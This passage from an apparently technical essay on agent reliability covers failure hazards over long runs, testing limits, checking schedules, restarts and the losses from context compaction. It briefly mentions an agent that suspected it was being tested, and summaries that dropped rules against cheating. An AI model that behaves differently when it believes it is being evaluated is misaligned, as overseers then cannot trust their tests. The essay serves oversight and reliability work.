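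A tester can avoid part of this problem by giving the agent the whole 100-hour job and scoring its work after an hour. The agent then has the full specification and all the files, as it would in real use. This works only if somebody can tell after an hour whether the work is still correct, and any prediction for the other 99 hours still depends on the assumption about k.

### Situations that the tests never reached

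Some failures depend on a particular situation, not on how long the agent has been running. Daniels and Tudor give the example of a program that mishandles February 29. If it starts on March 1, 2016, it will run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fail on February 29, 2020. In another of their examples, a counter can't go above 65,535, so the program works 65,535 times and fails on the next attempt.

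Their critics reply that these examples misuse the method. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, call the leap-day case a textbook mistake, because the tests should have sampled all the dates on which the program would run. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, adds that past runs don't usually justify confidence about an input the software has never received. In the counter example, trials must be independent and start from a known state, so the tester should reset the memory before each one.

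The replies are right about the statistics, but the tester still has to know what to sample, which is the hard part. The method has worked where engineers understand the conditions of use well. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in an emergency. The target was at most one failure per 1,000 demands, and statistical testing eventually showed with high confidence that the software met it. An agent that does short, standard jobs from a clean start resembles that system more than an agent on a 100-hour project does.

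Agents that keep notes from one job to the next violate the assumption that an agent resets between jobs. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, point out that even when a model's weights stay fixed, the agent changes as it summarizes its history, adds to its memory and revises stored facts. A first-day trial tests the agent only with an empty memory. The operator can keep that trial relevant by wiping the memory before each job, or can run trials with memories built up over months of use.

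Repeating the same few tasks gives less information than the number of runs suggests. Suppose the 1,000 runs consist of 50 tasks with 20 runs each, and the agent either always passes or always fails any given task. The tester then has only 50 independent observations, and the upper bound on failure is 5.8% instead of 0.3%. METR's data are not that extreme, but all of an agent's runs at a task agreed in 83% of cases. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, derive cautious bounds that allow for doubt about whether tests are independent. (This is Xingyu Zhao, a different researcher from the Zhao who reanalyzed METR's runs.)

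Even a large and varied sample can miss a rare trigger. If one job in 2,000 contains a situation that always makes the agent fail, 1,000 randomly chosen jobs have a 61% chance of not including it. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) therefore recommends concentrating tests on the most informative conditions and running agents through complete tasks with ambiguous instructions, partial tool failures and malicious content. If an agent fails 10% of the time when a tool returns corrupted data, and a tool does so once per 1,000 hours of real use, corrupted data adds about one failure per 10,000 hours. Testers need records of actual use to know how often a situation occurs, and they have to think of the situation before they can test it.

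Hardware engineers can expose unknown defects by raising the temperature, but software has no general equivalent. Littlewood and Strigini observe that software fails because of particular, often obscure combinations of events rather than too much of some identifiable stress. Testing an agent on longer tasks or with a fuller memory may strain it more, but passing doesn't show how it will handle an unfamiliar situation in a short task.

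Simulation makes it practical to run large numbers of tests. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to their argument after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and accepted that cheaper computing had eased the limits on testing time. Doubts about the test itself then matter more, such as whether the simulation is accurate and the scoring correct. An agent may also suspect that it is being tested, as Claude Fable 5.2 did with the vending machine, and more hours in the same simulation would not solve that problem.

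## When should a long deployment be checked or restarted?

Screening can't catch failures that begin later in a job, so an operator also has to check on agents while they work. A check might be a set of automated tests or a half-hour review by a colleague. Frequent checks take a lot of compute or staff time, but if checks are rare, an agent can build on a mistake for hours before anyone notices.

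### How often to check

Suppose a check costs c, a failure costs d for every hour that it goes unnoticed, and the operator makes n checks per hour. Checking then costs cn per hour. Failures occur at a rate of h per hour, and each goes unnoticed for half the gap between checks on average, which is 1/(2n) hours. The expected cost per hour is therefore

cn + dh/(2n)

More checks raise the first term and lower the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

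n = √(dh/(2c))

*Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* (Keller, 1974) derives the general version of the rule, in which the hazard h(t) and the rate of checking both change over time. The best rate of checking grows with the square root of the hazard, so a hazard four times as high calls for only twice as many checks. Even an operator who underestimates the hazard by a factor of four, and so checks half as often as they should, will have an expected cost only 25% above the minimum.

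Suppose a check costs $50, an unnoticed failure costs $100 per hour, and 37% of runs last 100 hours. The best gap between checks is then 1/√h hours, and the checks fall at these times:

| Check | k = 0.6 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 hours | 10 hours | 22 hours |
| Second | 14 hours | 20 hours | 36 hours |
| Third | 23 hours | 30 hours | 47 hours |
| Fifth | 44 hours | 50 hours | 66 hours |
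| Ninth | 91 hours | 90 hours | 97 hours |

All three shapes require nine or ten checks in the first 100 hours, but more of them come early when the hazard is falling and late when it is rising. For a bathtub curve, the checks would be close together at the start and end and further apart in the middle.

Keller's formula treats checking as continuous, so it is least accurate for the first few checks. The textbook chapter *Inspection Policies* compares it with the exact optimum in an example with k = 2. The formula puts the first check at 178 hours instead of the optimal 206, but by the 14th check it is less than 1% off.

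Evenly spaced checks do nearly as well as the ideal schedule. For runs that continue until they fail, checking every ten hours costs roughly 10% more than the best schedule, whether k is 0.6 or 2. A schedule designed for the wrong shape can cost much more. Using the k = 0.6 schedule when k is really 2 costs about a fifth more than the best schedule, while using the k = 2 schedule when k is really 0.6 costs about twice as much as the best. In that second case, the first check comes at 22 hours, when a third of the runs have already failed, and the surviving runs are then checked more and more often even though their risk of failure is falling.

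The hazard in these formulas is per hour of running time. If an agent works four times as fast as a person, a hazard of 1% per hour of human time is 4% per hour of running time, which halves the gap between checks.

The rule also assumes that a check finds every failure. If each check has a 50% chance of finding a failure, the failure lasts one and a half gaps between checks on average instead of half a gap, and the operator should check about 1.7 times as often. More checks won't help if the checker overlooks the same mistake every time. Checking afterward also doesn't limit the damage when an agent does something irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a file, so somebody has to approve such actions before the agent takes them.

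### Splitting a job into fresh runs

A check is also a chance to hand the work to a fresh run with a clean context. Suppose an operator divides a job of length t equally among m fresh runs. On a Weibull curve, each part has a cumulative hazard of (t/(ms))^k, so the total is

m × (t/(ms))^k = m^(1−k) × (t/s)^k

Splitting therefore multiplies the cumulative hazard by m^(1−k). For ten parts, this factor is about 2.5 when k = 0.6, exactly 1 when k = 1, and 0.1 when k = 2. The table shows the effect on a job that a single run completes half the time. Handovers are perfect in the first three columns of results, while in the last column each handover has a 5% chance of ruining the job.

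| Number of parts | k = 0.6 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 2, imperfect handovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 40% | 50% | 71% | 67% |
| 4 | 30% | 50% | 84% | 72% |
| 10 | 18% | 50% | 93% | 59% |

Every fresh run repeats the risky early period if the hazard is falling. Splitting a job avoids the dangerous late hours when the hazard is rising, but each handover adds a risk. Ten parts need nine handovers, and if each is 95% reliable, all nine succeed only 63% of the time. Four parts is the best choice in the last column. Even with k = 2, a single restart halfway through this job helps only if the handover succeeds more than 71% of the time.

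### Software rejuvenation

Software engineers have long restarted programs that degrade as they run. *Software rejuvenation* (Huang, Kintala and colleagues, 1995) described stopping a program in an orderly way and immediately restarting it in a clean internal state. A server can restart when it is least busy, and a long calculation can resume from a saved copy of its progress. Huang and colleagues built a reusable module for this and reported on its use in an AT&T system that collected billing data.

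Garg, Huang and colleagues explain why restarting works in *Minimizing Completion Time of a Program by Checkpointing and Rejuvenation*. Programs fail to release memory, fill up their queues and leave clutter in the operating system. This eventually causes a failure that would probably not recur if the program ran again after a cleanup. The simplest remedy is to reboot the computer. Restarting right after saving the program's state loses no finished work. In their calculations with Weibull failure times, the benefit of restarting grew as the shape parameter k rose above 1, where the hazard increases with running time. With a constant hazard, a restart only added the time it took.

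For a service that runs indefinitely, the operator has to choose how often to restart. Suppose a planned restart costs r and a failure costs f. If failures between restarts are rare, restarting every T hours costs about r/T + (f/T) × (T/s)^k per hour. When k is above 1, the cheapest interval is

T = s × (r/(f(k − 1)))^(1/k)

With k = 2, s = 100 hours, a $50 restart and a $1,000 failure, the cheapest interval between planned restarts is 22 hours. The service then costs about $4.40 per hour in restarts and failures, compared with about $11 if the operator restarts it only after it fails. When k is 1 or less, planned restarts never save money.

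### What agents lose when their context is cleared

Restarting an agent clears clutter from its context, much as a reboot clears leaked memory. But unlike leaked memory, which nobody needs, the context may hold the only record of what the agent has tried, decided or promised.

Agents often get a partial restart during a job anyway. When the history nears the model's context limit, the agent pauses, a model summarizes the history, and the agent continues from the summary. *Slipstream* (2026) describes this process, called compaction, as a routine part of long runs. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) warns that summaries introduce new errors when the agent has the least budget left to find and correct them.

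In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well an agent continues from a summary of its earlier work, using 200 tasks that it had solved three times out of three. They interrupted a successful run a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, and had one of 12 models shorten the history to about a tenth of its length. Continuing from the summary, the agent finished 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the 12. Both rates are below the 71% that a halfway restart needed in the example above.

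The test is severe, though, because the agent could take no more steps than the original run needed to finish. Some continuations might have run out of steps even with the full history. An operator can also keep more than a tenth of the history.

The loss depended on where the agent kept its progress. In web searches, success fell from 53% after an early interruption to 35% after a late one, because most of the evidence existed only in the history. In coding, success rose from 64% to 86%, because the agent's work was already saved in the project's files. With no history or summary, the agent finished 72% of the coding tasks from the files it had at the three-quarter point, compared with 16% when it started again from the original files with the same number of steps.

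When a summary left out information, the agent often repeated old work until it ran out of steps. The agent was more likely to stop too early when a summary presented a tentative finding as settled.

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found much less harm from compaction on long programming and research tasks, where agents also keep their work in files. They varied how full the context could get before compaction. GPT-5.4 had similar scores at the lowest limit, where it averaged at least 15 compactions per run, and at the highest, where it averaged no more than two. Claude Opus 4.6 was also largely unaffected. But when reproducing research papers, the older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 at the lowest limit and about 0.60 at higher limits. The study covered only 11 tasks, with two runs per setting, so it could have missed modest effects.

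If 15 fresh starts neither help nor hurt, the hazard may be nearly constant and the handovers nearly harmless, or the gains from a cleaner context may cancel the losses from the handovers. We can't tell from the scores which explanation is right.

They also hide a different kind of loss. One group of tasks had three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. The first summary dropped about one rule on average, and by the tenth about two were missing. In records of real programming sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can reread its files to see what it has built, but a rule that exists only in the conversation is lost once a summary omits it. The operator should therefore store such rules separately and give every fresh run the original wording.

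Permanent memory further complicates restarts, because clearing the current conversation leaves outdated or confusingly similar entries in the memory store. Zhu and colleagues tracked agents with permanent memory over 50 to 200 sessions and found that accuracy generally declined. Maintenance can also do harm. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the model that maintained an agent's memory, some agents lost facts they had previously kept, while those that looked facts up in a searchable store lost almost nothing.

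### Does dividing a plan among agents have to hurt?

The forum post discussed earlier argues that it does, because k is below 1. Its example is a 160-hour plan for agents with a T50 of 40 hours and k = 0.7. One agent completes the whole plan 16% of the time. If the plan is split among ten agents, each completes its 16-hour part 69% of the time, so all ten succeed only 2.6% of the time.

The arithmetic is correct, but k comes from a pooled curve. Raising 69% to the tenth power treats the parts as unrelated tasks of average difficulty. Parts of the same plan are more likely to be similar in difficulty. If the hazard within each plan is constant, the ten agents succeed on 16% of plans, the same as one agent.

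Splitting a plan helps if the hazard rises within it. With a within-task k of 1.9, about the median of Zhao's estimates for the leading models, dividing the plan into ten parts with perfect handovers would raise the success rate from 16% to 79%. But that value of k depends on the prefix assumption, so it is no better a reason to split plans than the pooled k is to keep them whole.

The post also compares the ten agents with one agent that makes ten attempts at the whole plan and succeeds at least once 83% of the time. Only the single agent gets retries in that comparison. If somebody can check each part and have an agent redo it when it fails, the ten parts take about 230 hours of work, compared with about 1,000 hours for retrying the whole plan until it succeeds. So even if k is 0.7 within each plan, dividing the plan saves more than three quarters of the work.

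These savings depend on being able to check unfinished work. Dividing the plan requires about 14 checks of parts instead of about six checks of complete plans. Tests can show whether half a program works, but it may be impossible to tell whether half an investigation is on the right track. Zhao's successful fresh starts on arithmetic chains began from results known to be correct. A bad part that passes its check spoils everything built on it. If the checker misses one failure in ten, about a third of the accepted plans will contain a mistake, whether or not they were divided.

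### When the shape is unknown

Few operators will know k for their own agents. Evenly spaced checks are a sensible starting point, since they cost only about 10% more than the ideal schedule in both the falling-hazard and rising-hazard examples. Keller also derived a schedule that minimizes the worst-case cost when the probability of failure is unknown. An extra check after the first hour can catch a faulty set-up. With the costs above, catching a failure then saves nine hours of unnoticed failure, worth $900, so the check pays for itself if at least 6% of runs fail in that first hour.

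The operator should also record whether each run is still correct at checkpoints fixed in advance. Suppose 80% of repeated runs of one 40-hour job are still correct at 20 hours. Then 64% should finish correctly if the hazard is constant, 71% if it falls with k = 0.6, and 41% if it rises with k = 2. A hundred runs would easily be enough to detect the rising hazard, but distinguishing the falling hazard from a constant one would take nearly 300. With a mix of jobs, the operator needs at least two runs of each, so that differences in difficulty aren't mistaken for a falling hazard.

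An operator can test whether a longer assignment makes the opening steps riskier by giving some agents a whole project and others only its first stage, then comparing their work at the end of that stage. Zhao recommends tasks with matching openings for this test, but the same job doesn't have to run at both lengths. When Zhao repeatedly split 100 arithmetic chains at random, using half at each length, the comparison still detected the effect in every split of one experiment and in 76% of the splits of another. If the whole project makes the first stage riskier, agents should receive one stage at a time, even if the hazard within each run is constant.

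An operator can test whether restarting helps without estimating k. They can copy the files at a point where the work is known to be correct, then let some runs continue with their full history and start others from a handover note. The difference between the two groups' success rates measures the benefit of a clean context minus any harm from the handover.

The operator should keep checking throughout the run while these records accumulate. They should space later checks further apart only if repeated runs of the same jobs show that the hazard falls as the work goes on.
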